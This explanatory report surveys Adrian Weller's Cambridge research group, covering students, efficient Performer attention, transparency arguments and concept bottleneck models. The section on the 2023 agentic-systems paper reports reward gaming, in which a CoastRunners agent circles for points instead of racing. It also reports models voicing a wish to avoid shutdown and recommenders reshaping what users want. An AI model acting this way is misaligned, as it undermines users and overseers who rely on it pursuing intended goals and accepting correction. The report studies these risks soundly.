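# Adrian Weller's doctoral students and research group at Cambridge, and his influence on their work

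## Who has worked in Weller's group and where they went

Adrian Weller is a Director of Research in machine learning at the University of Cambridge. He works on trustworthy machine learning, the study of whether people can understand, check and rely on systems that learn from data. His doctorate, completed at Columbia University in 2014, was more mathematical. It dealt with inference in graphical models, which means working out likely values for uncertain quantities from a network that shows how they depend on one another. Tony Jebara advised that work, and Zoubin Ghahramani then advised Weller's research at Cambridge, according to the Cambridge Forum for Sustainability and the Environment. The Computational and Biological Learning Lab (2022), where he works in the engineering department, announced his promotion to Director of Research. On a personal page dated July 2026, Weller also mentions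 earlier senior posts in finance, a Turing AI Fellowship for Trustworthy Machine Learning, and his role as head of Safe and Ethical AI at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

Five researchers have published with Weller on efficient attention, interpretability or human-AI interaction. He supervised the doctorates of all of them except Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga.

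| Researcher | Tie to Weller | Thesis or topic | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umang Bhatt | Doctoral student, 2019–2023 | Trustworthy AI and human-AI interaction | Assistant Professor, University of Cambridge (July 2026) |
| Katherine Collins | Doctoral student, with Richard Turner as a further advisor | Human-AI interaction and cognitive science | Postdoctoral fellow at MIT, visiting postdoc at the Princeton AI Lab (May 2026) |
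| Valerii Likhosherstov | Doctoral student, thesis dated December 2022 | *Random Features for Efficient Attention Approximation* | Waymo (July 2026) |
| Juyeon Heo | Doctoral student since October 2021 | Interpretability and robustness of neural networks | Still a doctoral student at Cambridge (July 2026) |
| Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga | Co-author | Models that explain decisions through concepts | Junior Research Fellow, University of Oxford (early 2026) |

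The university's record for Likhosherstov's thesis, *Random Features for Efficient Attention Approximation* (2022), lists Weller as the only advisor, and the engineering department and the Cambridge Trust as sponsors. The thesis is about the Performer, a version of the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) that needs less computation to process long inputs.

Bhatt's curriculum vitae shows the group's closest link between funding and research subject. From 2019 to 2023 he held a scholarship from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, paid for by DeepMind and the Leverhulme Trust. His current page ties that support to the Centre's work on trust and transparency. Weller was already leading the Centre's project on that subject in October 2018, when he gave the lecture *Trust Transparency and AI* (2018). So Bhatt came to Cambridge with funding from a programme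 whose theme Weller had helped set. After his doctorate he was an assistant professor at New York University, then returned to Cambridge, where King's College also made him a fellow.

None of the other three had funding that tied them to Weller's themes in this way. Collins credits the Marshall Scholarship with paying for both Cambridge degrees, with help from King's College and the Cambridge Trust. Heo had a Cambridge Trust scholarship for three years and then a fellowship from Apple. The University of Cambridge's *Juyeon Heo receives an Apple Scholar in AIML PhD fellowship* describes her aim as trustworthy AI in healthcare. She interned at Apple in 2024 and joined Google as a student researcher in June 2025.

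Some of Weller's students were already working on their subjects before they joined him. Bhatt was giving talks on explainability in 2018, while still at Carnegie Mellon University. Heo published a paper on fooling explanation methods in 2019, from Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, two years before she started at Cambridge. Collins arrived with an MIT degree in brain and cognitive sciences and was also a visiting student there with the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum during her doctorate. In its last year, she was a research associate at Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA). The Computational and Biological Learning Lab now lists her in Tenenbaum's group at MIT. Students also provided some of the guidance within the group. Bhatt says he co-supervised or mentored Collins's master's thesis, and he and Weller now share a doctoral student, Noah Broestl.

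Espinosa Zarlenga has written several papers with Weller, including the one on concept embedding models, which explain a prediction through ideas that a person can name. But Weller doesn't list him as a student or a former group member, and his biography at Gates Cambridge, which funded his doctorate, names no advisor. He took the doctorate in Cambridge's computer science department, not in engineering, and often publishes with Mateja Jamnik, also at Cambridge. He told the interviewer for Gates Cambridge's *More trustworthy diagnoses through better algorithms* (2022) that he had wanted from the start for systems to explain themselves through intuitive concepts. He had already spent three and a half years at the chip company Cerebras, which he said showed him how to turn an idea into a working product. The slides of Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga (2025), *Foundations of Interpretable Models*,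 list him as a final-year student, and their later *Foundations of Interpretable Deep Learning* lists him at Oxford.

Botty Dimanov worked on questions related to Espinosa Zarlenga's and also published with Jamnik and Weller. The entry for Dimanov's thesis, *Interpretable Deep Learning* (December 2020), lists Jamnik, Weller and Pietro Liò as advisors. Weller can therefore be credited with a share in Dimanov's supervision, but no such record shows that he supervised Espinosa Zarlenga.

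Besides Heo and Broestl, Weller lists Isaac Reid, Yanzhi Chen, Yichao Liang, Herbie Bradley, Shoaib Siddiqui and Arik Reuter as current doctoral students. Reid has extended random features, the mathematical technique used in the Performer, to graphs. Among former members, Miri Zilka, who studied data and algorithms in criminal justice, is now on the Cambridge faculty. Matthew Ashman went to the trading firm Citadel, Vihari Piratla to Google DeepMind, Weiyang Liu to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, and Julius von Kügelgen to ETH Zurich. Weller does not separate students from postdoctoral researchers in his list of former members, so it does not show whose doctorates he supervised.

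### What Weller argued in 2017

Two years before Bhatt arrived, Weller had set out a more sceptical position on explanations than his job titles might suggest. One kind of explanation, called feature importance, gives each piece of a model's input, such as a pixel or a word, a score for how much it contributed to the output. Dimanov's thesis describes this as the most popular approach to interpretability. For example, a system that tells wolves from huskies in photographs might label a picture "wolf", and a second algorithm would then score the patches of that picture. If the ears and muzzle score near zero and the snow behind the animal scores high, the developer learns that the system has been detecting snow and will probably fail on a wolf in a meadow.

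Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, used the wolves and huskies to show both what such explanations are good for and how hard it is to grade them. If two scoring algorithms highlight different patches, a person will tend to prefer the one that picks out the animal, but that preference doesn't show which patch the system relied on. Weller thought it more promising to ask how well the highlighted region predicts the system's output, and how small the region is. He also suggested judging explanations in general by giving one to somebody and seeing whether they get better at the task, which avoids having to measure what they understood. For example, "Try to control the center" is a good explanation of chess if beginners who hear it play better.

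The essay's main argument is about who benefits from transparency, and Weller distinguished eight uses of it. A developer wants to debug the system. A user wants to know roughly what it will do in unforeseen circumstances, or wants grounds to challenge a refused loan. The public wants to overcome a reasonable fear of the unknown, a regulator wants to trace what went wrong in a crash, and someone has to test the system for safety. He judged these six uses broadly good for society if the explanations are faithful, meaning they convey what the system really does and hide nothing important. In the last two uses, the user receives the explanation but the company benefits. The company explains a decision so that the user feels comfortable and stays, or explains a recommendation so that the user clicks and buys. Faithfulness is not a sufficient safeguard here, because the company can choose whichever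 of many true explanations suits it.

Weller worried that a company might soothe its users with empty explanations, and he drew on a psychology experiment from 1978 to support this. Researchers tried to jump the queue at a busy library photocopier. When they simply asked to use the machine, 60% of people let them in. When they added that they were in a rush, 94% did. When they instead added "because I have to make copies", which gives no real reason, 93% did. The experiment involved a small favour between strangers, so it makes Weller's concern plausible but doesn't show how often empty explanations satisfy software users.

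He also argued that true information, given to everybody, can leave everybody worse off. His example, which came to him from the mathematician Frank Kelly, is a case of Braess' paradox. Six cars must get from one side of a small road network to the other, and there are two routes. Each route has one narrow road, which takes 10 units of time for every car on it, and one long road, which takes 50 units plus 1 per car. Three cars choose each route, and every driver needs

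10 × 3 + 50 + 3 = 83 units.

Now the drivers learn of a shortcut that joins the two narrow roads and takes 10 units plus 1 per car. The first driver to try it needs 30 + 11 + 40 = 81 units, a small gain, so others follow. The traffic settles with two cars on each of the old routes and two on the shortcut. Each narrow road now carries four cars, and every driver needs

10 × 4 + 50 + 2 = 92 units.

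No driver can do better by switching back alone. Kelly's version also supposes that road works add 30 units to the shortcut half of the time. Drivers who never know when the road works are on will avoid the shortcut and take 83 units, while drivers who always know will average 87.5.

Other cases in the essay work the same way. In simulations by Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod, agents that could see one another's tribe evolved to cooperate with their own and cheat the rest, so making tribe visible led to discrimination. Publishing all the code and data behind a government risk score would expose private records and help people game the score. Weller also thought transparency could distract from the goal of reducing road deaths. He saw a case for allowing a self-driving car that passes demanding tests and almost never crashes, even if nobody fully understands it.

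Almost all of this evidence comes from economics, psychology and evolutionary simulation. It shows that transparency can do harm, which is all Weller claimed, but not how often. Finding that out requires experiments on explanations and studies of the people who receive them. Weller later expanded the essay into a book chapter, *Transparency: Motivations and Challenges*, whose abstract emphasizes agents with misaligned interests more.

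### The 2023 paper on agentic systems

Misaligned interests are also central to a paper that Collins, Bhatt and Weller signed six years later, but here one of the parties is a machine. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers should prepare for the harms of systems that act with less and less human direction. Notes beside the names of the paper's 22 authors mark those who made major contributions to the framing or the writing, and Collins, Bhatt and Weller have neither mark. Their authorship is good evidence that they were willing to endorse the paper, but not that its ideas were theirs.

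The authors treat agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it the more it shows four characteristics:

- underspecification: it can reach a goal without instructions on how to get there;
- directness of impact: its actions affect the world with no human in between;
- goal-directedness: it acts as if its designers had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective;
- long-term planning: its decisions depend on one another over time, or it predicts far ahead.

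A search engine scores low because a person who wants a literature review still has to type the queries, read the papers and write the text. A system that produces the review from the topic alone scores much higher. Chan and colleagues say a factory robot lacks agency, even if it runs for months unattended, because it does one fixed thing in one confined place.

Many scholars of technology object to calling software an agent because, they say, it hides the people who built it and excuses them from responsibility. Chan and colleagues share the concern about responsibility but favor using the word. An employer can be liable for harm that a carelessly chosen employee causes, and nobody thinks this makes the employee a tool. Chan and colleagues think the greater risk is assuming that developers fully control what a trained system does, because people who believe that will not notice when they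 are handing control over.

They expected agency to grow because it saves labour, armies fear falling behind their rivals, it brings researchers prestige, and regulators were not looking at it. They thought it might also emerge unplanned as models improve. They considered the objection that machine-learning products often fail, which should deter buyers, but argued that hype and investment would outweigh this, and they have turned out to be right about deployment.

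Some of the harms they foresaw are slow and spread out. A recommender system that learns to maximise engagement over months has an incentive to change what its users want, and could do so without any single recommendation looking harmful. Others concern power. Institutions might hand decisions over to systems piece by piece until people can no longer govern themselves collectively, or the few companies able to train the largest systems might gain still more control. A third group comes from behaviour that nobody asked for. In the video game CoastRunners, a system trained to maximise its score drove in circles for ever and scored well without finishing the race. The researchers were more careful about evidence that further training by reinforcement (learning from rewards) made a language model more likely to express a wish to gain wealth or avoid shutdown, because expressing a goal is different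 from pursuing it.

They tentatively suggest trials in simulation before release, limits on computing power, a ban on systems above a certain level of agency in fields such as health care or criminal justice, and a licensing body for algorithms modelled on the US drug regulator. They also hope that interpretability research would help to show how a system pursues its goal. That would take much more than the wolf-and-husky kind of explanation, because a feature-importance score accounts for one output, and Chan and colleagues point out that analysing a single decision is unlikely to reveal the plan behind a long series of them.

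## Theory and benchmarks: making attention cheaper on long inputs

Valerii Likhosherstov's doctoral research was about how much computation attention requires. Attention is the step in which a Transformer compares every token of a sequence (such as a word or a patch of an image) with every other. For each token, the network computes three vectors of d numbers, called the query, key and value. The queries and keys determine how strongly tokens influence one another, and the value holds the content that a token passes on. If one token has query q and another has key k, the score for the pair is exp(q·k), the exponential of their dot product. The network divides each score by the sum of all the scores for that query, a step called softmax, and uses the results as weights in an average of the values.

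A sequence of L tokens has L² pairs. For each pair, the dot product takes about d multiplications and adding the weighted value to the average takes about d more, so the total is on the order of L²d. Doubling the length of a document quadruples the work. The table of scores also fills L² entries of memory.

### How the Performer avoids the table of scores

Choromanski, Likhosherstov and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Attention with Performers*, found a way to estimate the same weighted average with computation proportional to L. This is hard because the exponential mixes each query with each key, which seems to require a separate calculation for every pair. The Performer replaces the exponential with a product of two pieces, one computed from the query alone and one from the key alone.

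The derivation needs one fact about the bell curve. Draw a vector w of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. For any fixed vector z, the average of exp(w·z) over all such draws is exp(|z|²/2). Setting z = q + k gives

average of exp(w·q) · exp(w·k) = exp(|q|²/2 + |k|²/2 + q·k).

Multiplying both sides by exp(−|q|²/2) and exp(−|k|²/2) leaves

average of exp(w·q − |q|²/2) · exp(w·k − |k|²/2) = exp(q·k).

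Transformers usually divide q·k by √d as well, and dividing q and k by the fourth root of d beforehand has the same effect.

Nobody can average over every possible w, so the Performer draws r samples. Each query becomes a list of r numbers, one per sample, and so does each key, with every number divided by √r. These are the random features. Stacked up, they form two matrices, Q' and K', with L rows and r columns each, and Q'K'ᵀ estimates the whole table of scores. But the network only needs that table multiplied by V, the matrix of values, and matrix products allow the brackets to move:

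(Q'K'ᵀ)V = Q'(K'ᵀV).

The bracket on the right is a small matrix of r rows and d columns. Computing it takes on the order of Lrd operations, and so does multiplying it by Q'. The sums for the softmax step come from the same calculation, with a column of ones in place of V.

For example, with L = 16,384, r = 256 and d = 64, the two main products in ordinary attention need 2L²d, or about 34 billion, multiplications. The Performer's two need 2Lrd, or about 537 million, which is 64 times fewer. Computing the features adds roughly another 2Lrd, so the Performer needs about 32 times fewer multiplications overall. Two matrices of about 4 million entries each replace the table of 268 million scores.

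### Why the samples are positive and orthogonal

Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues also moved the brackets in the same year as the Performer, using a simple fixed function in place of the exponential. Random features predate both, and the standard method built them from sines and cosines. That method also gives the right score on average, but single estimates can be negative, which can make the sum that the network divides by negative or close to zero.

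Suppose q and k both have length 2 and point in opposite directions. The true score is exp(−4), about 0.018. A single sample of the sine-and-cosine estimate can fall anywhere between −55 and 55. With the Performer's positive features, the two terms in w cancel, so every sample gives exactly the true score. Accuracy on small scores matters a great deal because most pairs of tokens in a long text are irrelevant to each other and have small scores.

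Using orthogonal samples, which are at right angles to each other, reduces the error further. Independent random vectors sometimes point in similar directions and partly duplicate information. Making them orthogonal spreads them out, and each vector is still Gaussian, so the estimate remains correct on average. At most d vectors can be mutually orthogonal in d dimensions, so the 256 samples in the example would come in four blocks of 64. Choromanski and colleagues proved that orthogonality helps in any dimension, but the guaranteed gain is small. With 64 samples in 64 dimensions, the mean squared error falls by at least 3% of the squared score.

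This part of the method had the longest history in Weller's work. Weller, Krzysztof Choromanski and Mark Rowland published *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Structured Random Orthogonal Embeddings* in 2017 and, with three other authors, *The Geometry of Random Features* in 2018. *The Geometry of Random Features* had shown the benefit for sine-and-cosine features only when d is large enough. Likhosherstov started his doctorate in October 2019, according to the University of Cambridge, so he joined a line of research that his supervisor had already begun. The Performer paper was also a Google project. Ten of its 13 authors, including Choromanski, list Google as an affiliation, and Likhosherstov worked there part-time during his doctorate. He is one of eight authors marked as equal contributors, a group that does not include Weller, the last author.

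### The experiments of 2020

The Performer's training time grew almost in proportion to the input length L on a GPU with 16 GB of memory. The model ran nearly as fast as a dummy network whose attention step returned the values unchanged, which is about as fast as any replacement for attention could be.

When the researchers copied a trained Transformer's weights into a Performer, the Performer's accuracy on a language benchmark started at only 0.07, because small errors in one layer grow in the next. Its accuracy recovered after a small fraction of the original training steps. On PG-19, a collection of books, sine-and-cosine features made training unstable, and positive features matched the ordinary Transformer only if the researchers redrew the random samples from time to time.

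They also trained 36-layer networks on protein sequences. The Performer matched exact attention, while two competing lower-compute designs, Reformer and Linformer, did significantly worse. The best result came from a Performer variant that replaced the exponential with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Because that variant does not estimate softmax, its success already raised the question of whether softmax was worth estimating.

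On images of 12,288 tokens, a Performer with 6 layers did as well as a Reformer with 12. On protein sequences joined to a length of 8,192, the Performer reached about 24% accuracy, while an ordinary Transformer stopped improving at about 19%. But to fit that Transformer into memory, the researchers had cut it to at most three layers of width 256, while the Performer had six of width 512. The comparison shows what a lab could train on the same hardware, which is a fair argument for using the Performer, but it is weak evidence about which kind of attention is better.

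### From FAVOR to FAVOR++

Likhosherstov's thesis, *Random Features for Efficient Attention Approximation*, covers three versions of the estimate. FAVOR used orthogonal samples with sines and cosines. FAVOR+, the version in the Performer paper, used positive features instead, which made training stable. But these features have no upper limit, so a rare sample that points along q + k can produce a very large value and outweigh the rest.

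*Chefs' Random Tables* (Likhosherstov, Choromanski and colleagues, 2022) removed that flaw with FAVOR++, which adds a term A|w|² inside the exponential and adjusts the other constants to keep the average correct. FAVOR+ is the case A = 0. If A is negative, features shrink when w is very large, so no single sample can dominate. The paper also derives the value of A that minimizes the variance. This value depends on the typical size of q + k and takes almost no computation. For sizes taken from a standard Transformer, the variance fell by a factor of more than e⁶⁰.

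The improvement on real tasks was much smaller. FAVOR++ beat FAVOR+ on all eight tasks of GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, but by modest margins, such as 81.25% against 80.26% on the largest task. ReLU or another fixed function scored highest on three of the eight. GLUE inputs are only 32 to 128 tokens long, so these scores test the quality of the estimate and not its use on long documents. In speech recognition, FAVOR++ improved the word error rate by 2.49% with 8 random features and 3.05% with 16.

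The thesis also covers memory. A Performer can process a sequence in pieces because the small matrix K'ᵀV is a running sum over tokens. Likhosherstov and co-authors showed in 2021 that training can then use working memory that does not grow with L, apart from storing the input, with no further approximation. They intended the method for devices such as phones and older GPUs.

### Random features on graphs

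Isaac Reid, a current doctoral student of Weller's, applied the method to graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. He first worked on a problem close to Likhosherstov's, publishing *Simplex Random Features* in 2023 with Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller. The University of Cambridge's *Adrian Weller* (2026) lists several later papers by Reid on graph random features, most of them with Choromanski.

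Many inputs have a structure that attention doesn't account for. The patches of an image, for example, form a grid, and it helps to give neighbouring patches more weight. The usual method is a mask, which multiplies each attention score by a number that depends on how the two patches are connected. A Performer never builds the table of scores, so it has no scores to multiply. Reid, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformer Topological Masking with Graph Random Features*, solved this by estimating the mask as a dot product too.

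Their mask adds up all the walks between two nodes, with shorter walks usually counting for more. To estimate it, the algorithm sends a few random walkers out from each node, stops each one after a random number of steps, and records where it went. Two nodes get a non-zero mask only if their walkers visited some of the same nodes. Each walker's record is short however large the graph is. Reid and colleagues proved that the computation required therefore stays proportional to the number of nodes N, provided that the number of edges per node and their weights stay bounded. Theirs was the first linear-time method for graphs of any shape.

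They tested it on image classification, with these accuracies:

| Attention | Cost grows with | ImageNet | iNaturalist 2021 | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no mask | N² | 74.1% | 69.9% | 56.7% |
| Linear, no mask | N | 69.3% | 66.7% | 54.3% |
| Linear, random-walk mask | N | 73.0% | 68.9% | 54.8% |

The mask recovered most of what linear attention had lost on the first two datasets and about a fifth on the third. It also improved predictions of how a scene of 32,768 particles moves when a two-armed robot acts on it.

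According to the paper, Reid and Choromanski conceived the project and designed the algorithms together, and Reid proved the theorems and wrote the text while a student researcher at Google. Weller is among ten people thanked for feedback and help with infrastructure.

Reid's later work relies less on random sampling. *Rotary Position Encodings for Graphs* (Reid, Sehanobish and colleagues, 2025) adapts a technique that language models use to represent word order. The technique rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that their dot product reflects the distance between the two tokens. The nodes of a graph have no natural order, so the paper takes their coordinates from the slowest-varying wave patterns on the graph. On a plain grid, this reproduces the ordinary technique. Because the method rotates each token separately, it works with linear attention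 without a mask. The paper was a spotlight at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

### Exact recall, and what large models use

The main objection to approximate attention is that it loses accuracy on tasks that need exact recall. To copy a phone number from a long contract, a network must put nearly all its attention weight on a few tokens, which requires very large scores for those tokens. The review *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) concludes that random features spread out this concentrated weight.

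The Performer paper's error formula shows how large the error can be. When the two vectors of length 2 point in the same direction, the true score is exp(4), about 55. With 256 independent samples, the typical error is about 186 times the score. In 64 dimensions, FAVOR++ reduces this to about 21 times, a large improvement but still too inaccurate for finding a phone number. Training can adapt a network to the approximation, as the recovery from 0.07 accuracy showed, but only by relying on gentler peaks or smaller vectors.

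Linear attention has another limit, which better sampling can't remove. When it generates text, it keeps only a fixed-size summary of everything so far. In the earlier example, that summary is K'ᵀV (16,384 numbers) plus 256 sums, while exact attention would store about 2 million numbers and keep adding more. In *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that a fixed-size memory cannot hold an ever-growing list of unrelated facts. In their small experiment, a network with a 64-number memory failed at exact retrieval 99.4% of the time, and adding one layer of full attention cut the error to zero. They note that the added layer also brought more memory, so the comparison was uneven.

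That proof works by counting bits and needs no unproven assumption. But two well-known proofs that attention cannot be made much faster than quadratic, by Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde in 2022 and by Alman and Song in 2023, assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems that was refuted in October 2026. These two proofs no longer rule out a fast and accurate algorithm, though the refutation does not itself provide one. Alman and Song's result applied only when queries and keys have large entries, which is also when random features perform worst.

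In practice, designers have responded to the recall objection by mixing softmax and linear layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that in these hybrids the softmax layers look things up and the linear layers help work out what to look for. Recall in linear layers can also be improved. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) reports tests that hide facts in inputs of about 2,000 tokens. On one test, a model using Kimi Delta Attention, a recent linear design, scored between 2 and 79 across four settings, and a modified version scored between 18 and 100. The unmodified softmax model scored between 89 and 99.

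Some of the largest open models now use hybrid attention. *SpectralShift* (2026) lists MiniMax-01, Nemotron-H, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear among the models that use linear attention. Qwen3.5 has three linear layers for each softmax layer, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). In July 2026 Kimi announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and accepts up to a million tokens of input. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls it essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear.

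These large models share the Performer's linear scaling with input length and its fixed-size summary, which other researchers also reached in 2020. None of them uses the Performer's own contribution, which was to estimate softmax with random features. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes how Kimi Delta Attention updates the summary. For each new token, it looks up the value stored under that token's key, writes in only the difference from the new value, and lets old information fade at rates that vary across the summary.

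Researchers still use random features for more specialised problems. *Attn-Forcing* (2026) applies the Performer's positive, orthogonal features to streaming video generation, and *Linearized 2-Simplicial Attention* (2026) applies them to a form of attention that compares tokens three at a time. *Data-Aware Random Feature Kernel for Transformers* (2026) is another attempt to improve the estimate, and builds on both the Performer and Likhosherstov's later work.

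## Experiments on models: explanations that people can check and correct

Dimanov, Bhatt, Jamnik and Weller found in 2020 that feature-importance scores are not a reliable guide to whether a model is fair. The scores do not necessarily match what the model does. Several of Weller's students and co-authors turned to models with built-in explanations, where a person can check each step against the picture and correct it.

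### What gets through a concept bottleneck

Koh and colleagues introduced the basic design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One part of the model takes an input, such as a knee X-ray, and predicts concepts that a specialist would recognise, such as bone spurs. Another part predicts the label, here the severity of the arthritis, from those predictions alone. If a radiologist notices that the model has missed a bone spur, they can correct that concept, which is called a concept intervention, and the model then recomputes its label. The bottleneck models were about as accurate as ordinary networks on the same tasks.

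How the two parts learn matters a great deal. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concepts, as human annotators recorded them. In joint training, which Koh and colleagues favoured, the two parts learn together by minimising a weighted sum of the errors on the label and the concepts.

Bhatt and Weller were among the researchers who tested whether the label depends on the concepts alone, in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021). They trained models on a set of 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts, but let each model use only one concept. A single concept gives fairly little information about the severity of arthritis, so these models should have done badly. A predictor given the true value of the single concept had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 on the severity grade, depending on the concept. Independently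 trained models did about as badly, but jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, lower than the true value of the concept alone would allow.

Extra information about the label must therefore have passed through the concept. This is possible because a bone spur is either present or absent, but the model represents it with a number that can take many values. For example, 0.91 and 0.97 both mean "bone spur", but the label predictor can learn to associate them with different grades of arthritis. This is called leakage, and it means that the list of concepts no longer fully explains the decision.

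Margeloiu and colleagues also used feature-importance maps to see which parts of a bird photograph a model used to predict each concept. The maps highlighted the whole bird for "wing pattern" and did not highlight the leg for "leg colour", even in independently trained models. They thought existing maps might be unsuited for this purpose.

Another, simpler explanation is that every bird of a species has the same concept labels in this dataset, so a network can get leg colour right by recognising the species from any part of the picture.

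### Two vectors for every concept

Ordinary bottlenecks also lose accuracy when the annotated concepts don't cover everything the label depends on. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by representing each concept as a vector instead of a single number. Weller is one of the paper's 12 authors.

For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the image: c⁺, which represents the concept as present, and c⁻, which represents it as absent. A small scoring function reads both and outputs p, the probability that the concept is present. The network then mixes the vectors in that proportion:

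p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻.

The model joins the mixed vectors of all the concepts end to end, and a single linear layer uses them to predict the label. A concept intervention sets p to 1 or 0, which leaves only the "on" or the "off" vector. In the bird experiments each vector had 16 numbers, so the 112 concepts took up 1,792 numbers, compared with 112 in an ordinary bottleneck.

Suppose the photograph shows an ivory gull in deep shadow, and the model gives "has white wings" a probability of only 0.1. To keep the arithmetic short, let each vector have two numbers, with c⁺ = (2, 1) and c⁻ = (−1, 1). The mixture is

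0.1 × (2, 1) + 0.9 × (−1, 1) = (−0.7, 1).

Suppose the label layer calculates the ivory gull's lead over the darker Heermann's gull by adding these two numbers to the total contribution of all the other concepts, which is −2. The lead is −0.7 + 1 − 2 = −1.7, so the model predicts "Heermann's gull". If a birdwatcher sets p to 1, the vector becomes (2, 1), the lead becomes 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, and the prediction changes to "ivory gull".

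The correction doesn't change the 1 in the second position. The network computed that number from the photograph, and it can hold any information that helps identify the species, even if it is unrelated to wings. This extra capacity gives the design much of its accuracy, but it is also the starting point for later objections to the design.

To prepare the model for corrections, the researchers set each p to its true value with a probability of 0.25 during training. They compared the design with an ordinary network and three kinds of bottleneck, on two sets of photographs and three synthetic problems. CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species. In the CelebA task, the models sorted faces into 256 classes that depend on eight attributes, only six of which they learned as concepts. In the synthetic Dot problem, two yes-or-no concepts are not enough to determine the label.

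| Model | CUB | CelebA | Dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 73.4% | 26.8% | 97.6% |
| Bottleneck, concepts rounded to 0 or 1 | 67.1% | 24.2% | 48.0% |
| Bottleneck, concepts as probabilities | 73.0% | 25.1% | 48.2% |
| Bottleneck with extra unlabelled numbers | 70.7% | 30.2% | 96.7% |
| Concept embeddings | 77.1% | 30.6% | 97.1% |

Adding unlabelled numbers to a bottleneck also raised its accuracy on Dot and CelebA, but corrections then had almost no effect, presumably because the label predictor could work without using the concepts. Concept embedding models responded strongly to corrections and overtook the ordinary bottlenecks on CelebA. On CUB, where the concepts cover the task well, most ordinary bottlenecks gained more when the corrections were right but lost accuracy faster when they were wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggested that even the wrong vector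 carries useful information about the label, which would explain why their model tolerated a few mistakes.

### Training a model to use corrections

Corrections take up a person's time. On CUB, an ordinary bottleneck needs about 13 corrections per image to go from around 68% accuracy to 90%, according to *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment* (2024). In *Learning to Receive Help* (2023), Espinosa Zarlenga, Collins, Weller and colleagues thought the problem was training, which usually does not reward a model for improving as it receives more help.

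Their version trains on simulated corrections. At each training step, the program reveals the true value of about a quarter of the concepts, then corrects up to six more, one at a time. A separate component picks which concept to correct next. It learns to imitate an oracle that is given the correct label and always picks the correction that most raises that label's probability.

The program penalises a wrong label both before and after these extra corrections, and the later penalty counts 1.1ᵀ times as much, where T is the number of corrections. With six corrections the factor is 1.77, so the later penalty carries 64% of the combined weight. After training, users can use the same component to choose which concept to check next.

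Without corrections, the best version scored 78.0% on CUB, slightly below the 79.0% of a concept embedding model in the same tests. On CelebA, it scored 38.1% and the concept embedding model scored 31.0%. The difference between the models grew with corrections. Correcting a random quarter of the concepts raised accuracy by about 10% on these datasets. After many corrections, the new model did better with randomly chosen corrections than the older model did with corrections chosen by the oracle.

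The researchers acknowledged that a model that relies more on corrections is also more vulnerable to malicious ones. Every simulated correction came from the dataset's labels, so the helper was never wrong or unsure.

### When the person correcting is unsure

Collins led the work on that last assumption, with Bhatt, Espinosa Zarlenga and Weller among her co-authors. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) let the person enter a probability instead of a yes or no. In tests with simulated uncertainty on chest X-rays and sums of handwritten digits, even a little uncertainty made interventions much less useful to models trained only on labels without uncertainty. Training on uncertain labels helped, but too much uncertainty in training did harm.

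Real doubt is harder to encode. The people who originally labelled CUB had marked their answers "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and the accuracy after interventions depended, sometimes dramatically, on what probability the researchers assigned to "probably" and how they distributed the rest. Somebody who can't decide between a dagger-shaped and a pointed beak may be quite sure that it isn't rounded, and spreading their doubt over every shape loses that information.

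So the researchers collected the probabilities directly. They recruited 89 people online, who each judged 28 groups of concepts, such as wing colour or beak shape, for two birds, giving 4,984 annotations. Participants picked the options they found plausible and dragged a bar to show how likely each was. They tended to set small probabilities too low and large ones too high. When the researchers gave these answers to the models as interventions, some interventions corrected a wrong species prediction and others made a correct one wrong, even though an oracle chose which concepts to use. Models trained on uncertain labels performed better with these answers, but still not well.

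The participants were paid volunteers, not ornithologists, and about half of the photographs were ones that the models regularly got wrong, so the results probably overstate the problem for an expert with typical cases. The calibration measure is also a bit unfair to the participants, because it took the usual features of the species as the right answer, and a person who honestly reported doubt about a hidden tail could lose marks.

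### The leakage objection

Leakage matters most when somebody has to act on the explanation. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If the model encodes clues about the spread in its value for "tumour grade", a doctor who corrects the grade also alters those clues, and the recommendation can change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

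Their main measure is the share of the uncertainty about the label that the learned concept removes, minus the share that the true concept would remove. For example, suppose a label is "yes" when at least one of two independent concepts is true, and each is true half of the time. The uncertainty about the label is 0.81 bits. Knowing the true value of one concept removes 0.31 bits, or 38%. If the learned version of that concept fully determines the label, it removes 100%, and the leakage score is 0.62.

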